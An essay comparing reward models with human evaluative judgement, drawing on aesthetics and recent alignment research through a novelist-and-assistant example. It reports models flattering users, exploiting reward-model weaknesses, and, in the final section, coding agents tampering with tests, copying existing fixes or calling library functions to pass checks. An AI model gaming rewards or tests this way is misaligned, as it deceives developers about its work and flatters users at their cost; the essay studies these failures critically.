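Confusing reward with value does much less harm if an episode ends after a single reply. The writer's rating may rest entirely on what she expects the comments to do for her book, but choosing the comments she expects most from is still the right policy, as long as her expectations are sound. If a developer instead adds up ratings over months of sessions, the assistant can collect the reward for progress again and again without that progress ever producing the result she expected.

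A user's satisfaction can matter as a cause of other goods, as a sign of them, or for its own sake. Suppose a kind word about her dialogue is worth 1 to the novelist as a pleasure, and 5 more because it gets her back to her desk. A second kind word that evening is worth only 1, because she is already at her desk. A reward function that gives 6 each time overvalues the second by 5, and the assistant learns to keep complimenting her while she is trying to write. When satisfaction matters as a sign, for example that the comments were accurate, more of it may be worth nothing, as with flattery. Treating means as ends in this way is a different error from conflating reward with value, and the bootstrapped return doesn't correct it.

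Someone who believes that only experience has final value can accept all of this. She can say that finishing a book is worth 20 because of how it feels, and that revision is a less pleasant experience on the way there. But she can't infer final value from the ratings, because each rating combines how good a session was with what the user expected it to lead to. To separate the two, she could ask writers who ended up with equally good books which series of sessions they would rather have had.

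Even perfectly separating means from ends would reveal only what people want as an end, given what they believe. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* describes a person who smokes only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. The paper leaves open whether an assistant that knew he wanted to be healthy and was wrong about cigarettes should help him smoke or act on what he would want if he knew better.

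## How reward models differ from human evaluative judgement

Even a reward model that perfectly separated means from ends would only predict what people choose. An editor who tells a novelist that candid comments are better than praise seems instead to be saying which comments deserve attention, and the novelist can ask her why. This difference matters to a developer who wants to justify a reward by users' experience, because the assistant trains on a network's prediction of the verdict someone would give after the experience, not on the experience itself.

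| Point of comparison | An editor's judgement | A standard reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The comments merit approval | People would tend to choose this reply |
| Reasons | She can give them and revise them | It returns one number |
| Experience | She has read the comments and responded to them | It needs no experience of them |
| Disagreement | She can say who would disagree and why | It turns pooled choices into one score |
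| Robustness | She may notice that an assistant is playing to her tastes | Its errors stay the same until someone retrains it |

### What a verdict claims

A popular verdict about beauty can be wrong on both Hume's view and Kant's. Hume held that beauty "is no quality in things themselves", but he also let the joint verdict of practised and unprejudiced critics set a standard. Kant noticed that someone who calls a wine pleasant will accept the correction that it is pleasant *to him*, while someone who calls a poem beautiful expects others to agree and thinks them mistaken if they don't.

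When people believe something, they take a stand on what is true, and when they decide, they take a stand on what to do. In *Aesthetic Rationality* (2018), the philosophers Keren Gorodeisky and Eric Marcus argue that people who make an aesthetic judgement take a stand on whether an object is to be appreciated, and that to make the judgement is to appreciate the object. A reader's pleasure in a poem presents the poem as deserving that pleasure, so the judgement is wrong if the poem doesn't deserve it. One person also can't make the judgement for another. A man may believe a friend who calls the poem beautiful, but he hasn't judged it himself until he reads it.

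A reward model's score predicts which reply people will choose, whereas an editor judges which reply is better. Suppose 70% of writers choose praise that misreads their ending over candid comments. A reward model that scores the praise 0.85 higher predicts their choices accurately, since ln(0.7/0.3) is about 0.85. An editor who agreed with the 70% would be mistaken, because the praise misreads the ending.

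Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, suggests that training on human feedback collects the verdicts of many "true judges", Hume's term for ideal critics. Hired labellers and users who leave heart reactions seldom meet Hume's conditions for a true judge. But a developer could train the reward model to predict judgements of merit by hiring experienced editors and asking them which comments are more accurate and useful, rather than which they like.

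That would be a real improvement, but predicting a judgement is still different from making one. A bookmaker can predict which novel a prize jury will choose without having an opinion about which is best. The developer makes the claim about merit when she uses the prediction as a reward, so she has to explain why those editors deserve her trust.

### Reasons and scores

Suppose an editor says the middle third of a draft drags because two scenes serve the same purpose, and the writer answers that the repetition is deliberate. The editor can reread the scenes and withdraw the criticism, or reply that readers won't notice the intention. If a reward model gives comments on the draft a score of 1.3, the score comes with no reasons that anyone could dispute. The developer can change it only by retraining or otherwise altering the network.

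A network can also predict rewards accurately by relying on the wrong feature. In an early demonstration, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal block. The training data contained the true rewards, so human error played no part. The network's predictions closely matched those rewards, but when the researchers altered the pictures, they found that the predictions depended on whether a goal block was visible. This worked in training because the agent covers the block when it arrives. When the researchers deleted the block, the network predicted a reward of nearly 1, although the agent had not reached the goal.

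An agent trained on this reward nevertheless did about as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a new grid with two goals. Michaud and colleagues point out that the agent would fail badly in a grid with an object that removed the goal blocks, because it would head for that object.

Many newer reward models write a critique before they give a verdict, which makes them look more like editors, but training may use only the verdict. In *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 judge screenshots of web pages. It wrote a score and a rationale for each of three aspects, such as layout. Writing the rationales may have made the scores more reliable, but the model being trained received only the combined score.

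A model's stated reasons may also not be what produced its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested this by having language models judge summaries and checking how their explanations changed when the labels on the summaries were changed. It reports that the judges often rationalised, though it covers only summarisation and gives no confidence intervals. Training on explanations can make rationalising worse, because a reward model receives only the text of an explanation and not the computation behind it. A plausible explanation can therefore score higher than an accurate one (*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, 2026).

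Developers have begun to train the reasons as well as the verdicts. The method in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies a reward for the right verdict by a reward for giving the reasons people gave. A judge with the right verdict and a match of 0.2 on reasons earns only 0.2. To measure such a match, *EnGRICH* (2026) counts the points that a model's critique shares with a human one:

F1 = 2M / (a + h),

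where M is the amount of matching, a is the number of points in the model's critique and h the number in the human's. If an editor makes four points and the model makes six, three of which match hers, F1 is 6/10, or 0.6.

*Judging the Justification* (2026) gives each rationale three scores and combines them with a geometric mean, so that one bad score counts heavily. For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63 and the geometric mean is 0.43. Methods like this can bring a model's stated reasons closer to those of a good editor, but a model could still learn to give the editor's reasons for a verdict it reached in another way.

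A reward model that uses a rubric can be designed so that its stated reasons determine its score. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each behaviour in a rubric a weight that anyone can read. The researchers fitted the weights to the preferences of Google's Gemma model, which they had asked to follow the written principles for Anthropic's Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, yet its fitted weight was positive. Because the researchers could see the weight, they could rule it out by fitting a second version in which undesirable behaviours could not receive positive weights. This is close to revising a reason, although the researchers made the revision, not the reward model.

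Rubrics may also make a judge less likely to mistake failure for success. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, used tasks with known outcomes to improve a rubric for judging whether an AI agent had succeeded. The share of failures that the judge passed as successes fell from 17.3% to 11.5%. This is a fall of about a third, or three cases, although they describe it as roughly half. The judge's overall agreement with the true outcomes did not improve significantly.

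People rationalise too, which is probably the best reply to all of this. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, mention psychological theories on which reasons don't typically cause our actions, and answer that reasons can justify an action even if they didn't cause it. If an editor says the middle third of a draft drags, the writer can check it, whatever led the editor to say so. A true reason from a reward model is just as useful to the writer. But the assistant is trained on the score, so a good critique is no protection if something else determined that score.

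### Verdicts without the experience

A reward model is trained only to match people's verdicts, and it doesn't need experiences to do that. On Gorodeisky and Marcus's account, it therefore makes no aesthetic judgement unless it also feels something about what it scores. Whether any AI system has experiences is an open question.

A developer who thinks outputs are good because of what users experience can reply that a reward model doesn't have to share that experience to measure it. A doctor can predict that a drug will relieve a patient's pain without feeling any pain herself.

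The reply works as long as the predictions are accurate, but in training there is often no experience to check them against. InstructGPT's reward model, for example, scored responses that nobody had labelled, so no one had had the experience or made the judgement that each score stood for. Someone who counts possible experiences, as Peacocke and Grant do, can accept this in principle. But the predictions become less certain as training goes on, because the responses become less like the ones people read and compared.

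A reader's experience can also depend on facts that are not in the text. Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023) observe in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment* that people treat a work partly as a sign of the conditions that produced it. They discuss the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who read a chatbot's account, written in the first person as if by him, of why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The account sounded noble, but he dismissed it as vapid, and it left out how he actually came to write the book.

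A writer may treasure the sentence "I cried at the last chapter" in a friend's letter and find it hollow in a reply from an AI assistant. A reward model that receives only the sentence gives it the same score in both cases. A developer can fix this by adding the source to the input, or by collecting ratings only from people who know they are reading an assistant's words. Neither fix works for facts that are unknown to both the developer and the raters, such as whether the assistant sends every writer the same compliment.

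### Disagreement

Suppose 100 writers compare two sets of comments, and 60 choose A while 40 choose B. The usual formula for pairwise choice gives A a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The lead is the same whether every writer leans mildly towards A or 60 firmly want A and 40 firmly want B. An assistant that always sends A will suit most people reasonably well in the first case, but in the second it will give 40 writers something they reject.

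If 60 writers choose A and 40 choose B, asking each writer again would show whether their preferences are fixed. If every writer independently chooses A with probability 0.6 each time, a writer gives the same answer twice with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. If their preferences are fixed, every writer gives the same answer twice. An editor might not need to repeat the question, because she could ask the 40 what they disliked about A. If the 40 write thrillers and the 60 write family sagas, the developer should send different comments to each group.

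The obvious remedy is to predict each person's preferences separately, and researchers have started to test reward models on this. It isn't clear yet how far these tests can guide developers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared its ranking of reward models with how well they worked in use. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the correlation was 0.26 when developers used the reward model to pick the best of several replies, and 0.37 when they used it in reinforcement learning. Two other personalised benchmarks did worse, with correlations of at most 0.14.

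A single person's preferences can also vary. Lambert points out in *The Nature of Preferences* that people's preferences may shift as they label many examples in a row, although reward models usually treat the labels as independent. The way an interface displays the options can also change which one a person chooses.

### Hard choices

A person may also have no preference to predict. Suppose the writer has two ways to revise her novel. Version A is lean and suspenseful, and version B is slower but more moving. She thinks hard and finds neither better. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that the two versions still need not be equally good.

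To see why, suppose the writer improves A slightly by fixing one clumsy sentence, and call the result A+. She prefers A+ to A. If A and B had been equal, A+ would be better than B. But fixing one sentence doesn't settle whether she should write the suspenseful novel or the moving one. So A was neither better than B, nor worse, nor equal to it. Chang calls such options *on a par*.

A single score cannot represent the judgements of someone who finds neither A nor B better, prefers an improved version, A+, to A, and still finds neither A+ nor B better. If r is the score, the first judgement requires r(A) = r(B). Since r(A+) is greater than r(A), it must also be greater than r(B), which contradicts the last judgement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such cases *preferential gaps* and cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete in this way. Their example is a choice between a democratic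 country where one risks severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom.

One could object that one of the two novels really is better and the writer just can't tell. A defender of reward models could reply, more practically, that if fixing the sentence raises the score by 0.02, the model predicts that people will choose A+ over B only 50.5% of the time. That may be close enough as a prediction of choices.

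Maximising the score causes a problem because even a tiny lead then decides the choice. The assistant would write the suspenseful novel because one sentence had put it ahead. An editor who saw that the choice was hard would probably leave it to the writer, who might make it by deciding what kind of novelist she wants to be.

One alternative Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest is to use several numbers. If we score suspense and feeling separately, A might get (8, 5), A+ (8.1, 5) and B (5, 8). A+ ranks above A because it has more suspense and equal feeling. Both have more suspense than B but less feeling, so the scores don't rank either of them against B. The assistant can detect this and ask the writer what she wants.

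### Accuracy and bias

Benchmarks for reward models typically contain replies that people or other checks have marked as better or worse, and measure how often the model scores the better one higher. On the original RewardBench, where guessing gives about 50%, the models listed in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) average between 86.7% and 93.6%. They score between 76.1% and 89.7% on the benchmark's difficult chat questions. But *RewardBench 2* (2025), the benchmark's successor, concludes that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for training with human feedback.

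One reason is that an accurate model can have consistent biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 table. To measure length bias, they wrote three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a correct one of about 170 words, a wrong one of similar length and a correct one of nearly 480 words. A model without length bias should prefer the short and long correct answers to the wrong one equally often.

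All five models failed this test. The oldest favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, so that a short wrong answer could score higher than a long correct one. The developers of these newer models had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

The models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When the answer was wrong, all five scored a flat assertion higher than a hedged one, although most editors would rather an assistant admitted it was unsure. Fein and colleagues also found that the order of the answers and their resemblance to a particular language model's style affected the scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines biases in how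 reward models respond to the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold passages.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested public reward models for bias towards agreement. For each prompt in which a user held a mistaken belief, the researchers generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On a significant share of prompts, the replies that agreed had the higher average score. A developer who selects the top-scoring reply to such a prompt will tend to reinforce the user's error.

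Some of these biases are easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on hedged and direct answers and found the direction in which the two differed. They then subtracted that component before the network computed its score:

h_new = h − (p · h) p,

where h is the list of numbers that represents the answer inside the network and p is the direction, scaled to length 1. After this change, every model preferred direct answers on questions that it ranked correctly and hedged answers on those it got wrong. The method also reduced the biases towards length and answer order. Sycophancy and sensitivity to style were more complex, and removing one direction did not fix them.

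Correcting one bias may strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that an assistant in training can shift its efforts to whatever bias the developer has left in place. Rubrics have this problem too. The paper cites a study in which 90.2% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that reward a reply for *containing* something. Longer replies are more likely to satisfy such criteria, and replies grew longer in training.

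People share some of reward models' biases, and an editor's biases can be as bad as a model's on any one reply. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, researchers have estimated that length is a dominant style factor in how people vote when they compare chatbots, so a reward model that gives long replies higher scores may be correctly predicting its raters' preferences.

### Decline under optimisation

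The difference grows when an assistant trains against the reward model for a long time. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in 2022. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimised against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. When they optimised by picking the best of many replies, the gold score roughly followed

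gold score = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.1 for β, the gold score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5. By the time d is 8, it has fallen to 1.6.

More recent results are less clear-cut but support the same conclusion. The model that learned to say goodbye too often had exploited a weakness in a reward model that predicted users' heart reactions. An editor would probably notice the third "Sending Love!" and stop rewarding it. Human evaluators can also be fooled, and those given three minutes to check an answer approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. But a person who discovers a trick can change her standard, while a finished reward model keeps rewarding it.

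### Predicting taste better than people do

Despite these differences, *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, May 2026) found that an AI system was better than people at predicting what someone would like. Thirty people each rated 300 photographs for beauty, from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. A language model then asked each person 35 questions about their tastes. The system learned from the interview and 255 of the person's ratings, then predicted the other 45.

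Each participant also tried to predict the ratings of five others, using the same 255 rated photographs and interview summaries, with no time limit. People had the largest average error of all the predictors. The system's average error was 0.549 points, and for 22 of the 30 participants it was more accurate than the best of the five human predictors.

An ordinary image network that used only the photographs and ratings had an error of 0.561 and also beat the best human predictor for 22 participants. GPT-5, which saw only 12 of a person's rated photographs for each prediction, beat that predictor for 16. The interviews were therefore not the main reason the full system outperformed people. They seem to have helped most with photographs people loved. On the 59 ratings of 5, the full system's error was 21% lower on average than the image network's.

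The human predictors' errors leaned towards their own tastes. If a predictor liked a photograph more than the other person did, her guess tended to be too high. This is a problem for using a human editor to stand in for the user. The editor's own experience of the comments, which the reward model lacks, may mislead her about the writer's experience of them.

When the participants rated the 45 photographs again more than two weeks later, their new ratings were, on average, further from their original ones than the system's predictions were. Abe and colleagues conclude that an AI system may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than their future self does.

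This doesn't necessarily mean that the system understands her taste better than she does. Suppose each rating is her settled taste plus a random error from her mood that day. A predictor that has learned her settled taste is off only by the error in the rating it predicts, whereas the gap between her two ratings reflects the errors in both. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, that gap is on average √2 times as large as the predictor's error, so a typical mood error of 0.5 gives a difference of about 0.7 between her ratings. Her first rating would therefore predict her second less accurately than a good predictor would, even if she knew her settled taste perfectly.

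The study also had only 30 participants, all in their twenties and 25 of them men, and they rated only photographs, which people can take in at a glance. Ratings of comments on a novel may be harder to predict, because a comment's value depends on a long draft and on what the writer is trying to do. Even so, the study is good evidence that a system can predict our judgements without sharing our experiences.

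### Whether prediction amounts to judgement

Abe and colleagues had no measure of which photographs were beautiful apart from the ratings, so a prediction was right if it matched what the person said. In human judgement, by contrast, if the editor and the writer disagree about the praise, either could be mistaken.

Suppose a reward model perfectly predicts the writer's ratings. It predicts that she will give the praise a 9 when she first reads it and a 4 once she learns that it misread her ending. These predictions don't establish which rating the praise deserves. The developer has to choose which rating to use as the reward, and that choice is itself an evaluative judgement.

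A reward model that predicted better might come closer to human judgement. To predict how every new fact or argument would change the writer's verdict, it would have to represent much of what a good editor knows about drafts. If it also gave the reasons that actually determined its scores, and dropped them when someone refuted them, it would be hard to deny that it was judging. Gorodeisky and Marcus could still object that it feels nothing. That objection is strong for the beauty of a poem but weak for most comments on a draft, since no one needs a feeling to judge that the narrator's age is wrong. Current reward models are far from meeting these conditions, as their response to phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" suggests.

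Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that saying someone prefers A to B conveys very little, because it leaves out the concepts that explain why. People usually decide with richer concepts such as beauty, humour or health, which both describe a thing and evaluate it. The researchers propose a three-stage model of human decisions. A person first *evaluates* the options under each concept that matters, then *commensurates* the results by weighing them against each other where she can, and finally *decides*.

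Suppose the writer scores the candid comments 9 for accuracy and 4 for kindness, and the praise 2 and 9. While she is revising, accuracy might count for 80% and kindness for 20%, so the candid comments win by 8.0 to 3.4. On the night before a public reading, she may only want encouragement. If the weights are reversed, the praise wins by 7.6 to 5.0. Her choice changes even though she still gives each reply the same scores. A reward model trained on her choices without information about the occasion would treat the change as inconsistency.

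Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a start for a reward model to learn such concepts as features and give each a weight, as rubrics do, but they doubt that a list of features is enough. Judging whether a research paper is *novel* requires comparing it with what the field already knows. To judge whether an action was *helpful*, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to doing it. They think language models have learned something about how people use such words, but would not model people well on their own.

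Some evidence suggests that users don't distinguish these concepts either. Karim had 117 people rate texts from four language models on qualities such as clarity, originality and prose quality. A single underlying factor accounted for 63.2% of the variation, and clarity and prose quality were almost equally related to it. If most users form one overall impression, a single number may capture most of the information in their ratings.

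The wording of the question changed what people chose. Karim asked some participants to pick the model whose writing was most beautiful, and others to pick one for their own use. The first group tended to choose shorter and more direct texts, while the second gave more weight to originality and prose. If a developer asks only "Which do you prefer?", each rater has to decide whether to judge the beauty of the writing or pick a model they would use themselves.

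## Justifications that do not rest on experience alone

When developers write the question that raters answer, they choose what the reward will measure. They could ask which of the assistant's comments a writer enjoys most, which deserve her approval, which a good assistant would send, or which would make her life go better. They could also skip the raters and count the errors the assistant finds. Each choice gives a different reason for rewarding an output highly. The alternatives to enjoyment don't rest on the user's experience alone, but some may still be circular or reward a substitute for what the developers intended.

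### Merit as basic

Experientialists explain a work's merit by the value of experiencing it. Some of their critics think that no other kind of value explains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Gorodeisky, Marcus and Shelley, who wrote the entry, among those who treat aesthetic value as basic. They do offer a definition of a sort. When a reader finds the last line of a poem beautiful, her experience presents the line as deserving that very experience. A thing therefore has aesthetic value if

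it merits an experience of it as meriting that very experience.

Gorodeisky and Marcus take the experience to be a pleasure and Shelley takes it to be a perception, though he thinks the two views may be more similar than they seem.

This definition is *reflexive*, because the experience it mentions refers back to itself. It avoids the circle that Watkins and Shelley found in experientialism, because the reader's experience doesn't give the line its value. But the definition uses the idea of merit without explaining it, so someone who lacked that idea would learn nothing from it. Shelley accepts this. He claims only to point out which value he means by aesthetic value, as a parent might teach a child the word "turquoise" by pointing to a tile, and not to break that value into simpler parts. He also admits that the arguments for this approach are far from decisive.

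A developer can't train an assistant on the definition alone. Suppose one developer thinks candid comments merit approval and another thinks warm praise does. Both can accept the definition, so they can't use it to decide which to reward. They would have to identify what merits approval some other way, for instance by training a reward model on experienced editors' verdicts, and that model could still pick up biases such as a preference for long comments.

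A standard based on merit handles substitutes such as flattery well. As in Grant's theory, undeserved delight does not count in flattery's favor. Two different sets of comments might merit equal approval, but then both are good, so scoring them equally does no harm.

The theory fits comments on a draft less well than it fits poems. The comment about the narrator's age merits belief because it is true and action because readers would notice the mistake, whether or not the writer experiences it as deserving that experience. A developer who borrows the theory would therefore keep the idea that outputs can deserve a response but drop this reflexive requirement. She would also have to say what makes comments deserving. Accuracy and insight are the obvious candidates, and on this view they count even when nobody enjoys them. The writer's experience can still be evidence of merit, since it is one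 way she discovers that a comment is good.

### Departing from existing taste

If merit and taste can differ, a system that matches people's tastes perfectly may miss some of what is valuable. In *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, Helliwell (2024) argues that the usual aim of aligning AI systems with human values covers aesthetic values as well as moral ones. She suggests, using examples from computer vision, that AI systems may already be out of line with human values in art. She grants that this can be a concern for AI creativity, but concludes that we don't want AI systems to share our aesthetic values fully. The description of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *#14 Alice Helliwell* goes further, suggesting that future systems might create aesthetic value by challenging human tastes instead of copying them.

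This is a serious problem for rewards based on ratings. If 80% of readers dislike an unfamiliar kind of poem, training on their choices will make such poems rarer, including any that readers would have come to admire. But departing from taste is not a merit in itself, since a model that printed random letters would also depart from nearly everyone's taste. A developer who wanted to reward good departures would need a way to recognise them. If she counted a poem as good because readers later came to enjoy it, she would be relying on experience again, and the system might have produced the taste that led them to enjoy it.

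The argument is also harder to apply outside art. A reader who dislikes a strange poem can stop reading and has lost little, but a man who asks an assistant about a mole could be harmed if it takes an unconventional view of skin cancer.

Comments on a novel fall somewhere between the two. An editor who only confirms the writer's taste is of little use to her. An unusual reading of her ending may be the most valuable comment she gets, but an unusual opinion about her narrator's age is an error. Even where taste is the right thing to challenge, the novel belongs to the writer. An assistant that strongly prefers fractured timelines might write fine experimental fiction and still be a bad adviser to someone writing a family saga, because an adviser's job is to help with the book the writer wants to write.

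### The standards of a role

Lopes offers an alternative to hedonism that starts from what people do. On his *network theory*, as the Stanford entry explains it, people have aesthetic reasons when they hang a poster, plan a garden or choose a novel for a book club, and these are fundamentally reasons to do such things well. The skills they need depend on their role in a particular social practice. Commenting on drafts is also a practice, and the editor's role in it has standards.

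Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system serving one person in a particular role should be trained to meet the standards appropriate to that role. In their view, developers already do this more than they realise. For example, InstructGPT's labellers judged whether replies were helpful, truthful and harmless, so their choices were evidence of how well the replies met those standards, although the developers described the result as alignment with people's preferences.

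For a general-purpose assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest the ideal of a *good assistant*, which would admit that it is unsure what a person wants. It would leave hard choices to that person, such as the novelist's choice between the suspenseful and moving versions of her book, and let the person's values develop without manipulating them. It would also respect other people's values, so it would not suggest putting the sister's medical history into the novel, even if the novelist would like the idea.

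Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate these standards. These people could agree on general requirements for one system or a whole class of systems without settling every detail of training. Developers could then train on people's judgements of whether replies meet those requirements.

The way objections are counted can change the verdict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Suppose 90 people would each gain 1 unit of benefit from it, while 10 authors would each lose 5. The total is 90 − 50 = +40, which favours the model. If the authors have a veto, the model can't copy their work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the respect people owe one another could justify such a veto. For judgements of harm, they suggest choosing the raters the harm would affect most, or even giving all the weight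 to the person with the strongest objection.

That last rule could give one person too much power. A reader who hates thrillers might stop the assistant from helping anyone write one. To exclude such objections, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that standards should be ones nobody could *reasonably* reject. In the novelist's case, her sister could reasonably object to having her medical history published, and other authors could reasonably object if the assistant copied their prose. The reader who hates thrillers has no reasonable objection, because they can avoid reading them.

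The proposal may be circular, depending on what makes an objection reasonable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that the standards get their authority from fair agreement, which raises a version of Socrates's question: are the standards good because people agree to them, or do people agree to them because they are good? A reasonable objection needs a reason that comes before the agreement, such as the sister's humiliation. If those reasons are independent of the agreement, the proposal is not circular, but the agreement is then not the only thing that justifies the standards. The proposal is circular if "reasonable" just means "acceptable under the agreed standards".

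People may also never agree on standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that developers could use the standards people *would* agree to, and that people who disagree can use separate systems when those systems hardly affect anyone else. Where a system could do serious harm to others, they hope that people will at least agree on minimum safety standards. The appeal to hypothetical agreement is the weakest of these answers, because someone has to work out what everyone would accept, and a developer who does this herself may be biased toward concluding that they would accept her product. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that fair agreement would require new political and economic institutions. Researchers would also need to be clearer about values before they could negotiate over standards. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, finds that they often don't specify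 what they mean by human values.

Role-based standards rule out flattery as a substitute for help, because an editor's job includes telling the truth about the draft. Flattery may still survive training, because raters can only judge whether a reply *seems* to meet the standard. For example, a reply could present both versions of the novel in a balanced tone but leave out the main drawback of one.

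Under this proposal, the writer's experience still matters in two ways. Her reactions show whether the assistant was respectful and understood her, which are both parts of its job. She is also one of the people whose objections count when others set the standards. But her enjoyment of the suggestion doesn't override her sister's objection.

### Whether a high-scoring life would be good

An assistant could meet every standard of its role and still leave its user no better off. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the philosopher Butlin starts from the user's welfare. He argues that AI systems should serve a given set of a person's values only if a life that scored highly on a measure derived from those values would be good *for that person*.

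Applying the test requires some idea of a good life. Butlin uses a list of goods that philosophers have proposed, which includes experiences such as pleasure and happiness, the social goods of friendship and virtue, and forms of excellence including knowledge, achievement and the development of one's abilities. He also recommends being suspicious of any target that would give a high score to life in Nozick's experience machine.

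We can apply this test to the sum of a writer's ratings. Suppose an assistant flatters her, and she rates each of 50 sessions 8, for a total of 400. With a candid assistant, she would have rated each session 6, for a total of 300, and finished a book she could be proud of. Her life with the flattering assistant contains more pleasure, but much less achievement and less knowledge of her own work. It is probably the worse life on Butlin's list, so the sum of her ratings is a bad target.

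Butlin applies the test to human reward functions, not to ones that developers write. A person's reward function, in his sense, describes her innate disposition to treat some things as good or bad when she learns what to value. Food and some kinds of social contact have positive values, and injury has a negative one. People have to learn to value books, sports and particular friends. An AI system might take this innate function as its target, on the grounds that it describes a person's most fundamental values.

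He sees some reasons for optimism. A life high in this kind of reward would include plenty of food and little suffering. It would also include good relationships, provided that real relationships were highly rewarding and fake ones were not. Achievement and knowledge are the goods most likely to be missing. But psychologists think people are motivated to learn and explore for their own sake, and some researchers explain this by proposing that progress in learning is itself rewarding. If so, a high-reward life would also include knowledge and new abilities.

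Butlin then gives three reasons for pessimism:

- *Where the reward comes from.* In standard reinforcement learning, reward reaches the agent from outside. Animals, however, generate their own reward signals from what they perceive. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of the field, concluded that the learning agent is strictly something inside the mind. If he is right, electrical stimulation of the brain could produce a life very high in reward.
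- *How reward is related to pleasure.* If reward simply is pleasure, a life in the experience machine could score as highly as any other. This doesn't follow if pleasure is only a signal of reward or one kind of reward, but researchers haven't settled which it is.
- *Whether people have a reward function at all.* The brain seems to use several systems to learn values, and they may not share one reward function. Reinforcement learning may even be a poor model of how people choose.

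Brain stimulation and the experience machine could make a high-reward life a bad one, so they may be direct failures of the test. A separate doubt is whether people have reward functions. If they don't, there may be nothing definite to test.

The welfare test is circular only if a developer defines a good life by the measure she is testing. If she defined it as a life full of high ratings, for example, a reward based on ratings would pass. Butlin avoids this by using an independently drawn-up list of goods. But the list includes goods other than experience, so a hedonist will object that using it assumes a view of welfare she rejects. The test can show that a reward conflicts with this wider view, but it can't by itself prove that the view is right.

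This view of welfare rules out many substitutes. The 40 letters from invented readers would give the writer pleasure without any real contact. It also rules out having the assistant write the whole novel overnight, which checks on the finished book would miss. The book might be excellent, but the writer would have achieved very little. In practice, though, a developer can't easily measure achievement. If the developer asked the writer once a year how much she felt she had achieved, an assistant could raise the answer by persuading her that she had done well.

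Rewarding an assistant for a person's welfare could also make it overbearing. Suppose the novel is making the writer miserable and she would probably be happier gardening. An assistant that aimed at her welfare might keep steering her towards gardening when she only wanted help with the ninth chapter. A good assistant in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' sense would respect her decision to keep writing. Under Butlin's test, her experience matters for its own sake, since pleasure and happiness are on the list, but other goods can outweigh it.

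### Passing tests

For some tasks, developers can reward an outcome without asking anyone's opinion. Computer code is the main example, because a test can run a program and check what it does. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen models, describes how to build a reward from a bug that programmers have already fixed. The developers restore the program to its faulty state and ask an AI agent to repair it. The tests must fail on the faulty version and pass on the programmers' own repair. The agent earns a reward only if its repair passes the tests.

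Rewarding a program repair for passing tests isn't circular, because whether the program passes doesn't depend on whether anyone likes it. But the standard is what the person who asked for the repair wanted. Passing the tests is only a signal of that, and it can be wrong. The Qwen team found some tests that were unrelated to the task and others that required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake.

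Agents also commonly find substitutes for doing the task. *The Verification Horizon* describes agents that looked up the original repair or tampered with the tests. Attempts in which an agent retrieved an existing solution passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. After the researchers screened out poor tasks and monitored how agents reached their answers, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three sets of tasks, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The cheating was therefore largely preventable in this case, though the researchers expect stronger models to find new weaknesses.

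A substitute for the requested work can even do exactly what the test measures. *TritonRL* (2025) describes models that were asked to write custom kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. Some models called a ready-made function from a standard library instead, which passed the tests even though they had not written the kernel. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes defences against similar shortcuts. Official test suites are public, so an agent could copy the expected answers into its program. The developers therefore also run altered versions of the tests, whose answers the agent has never seen.

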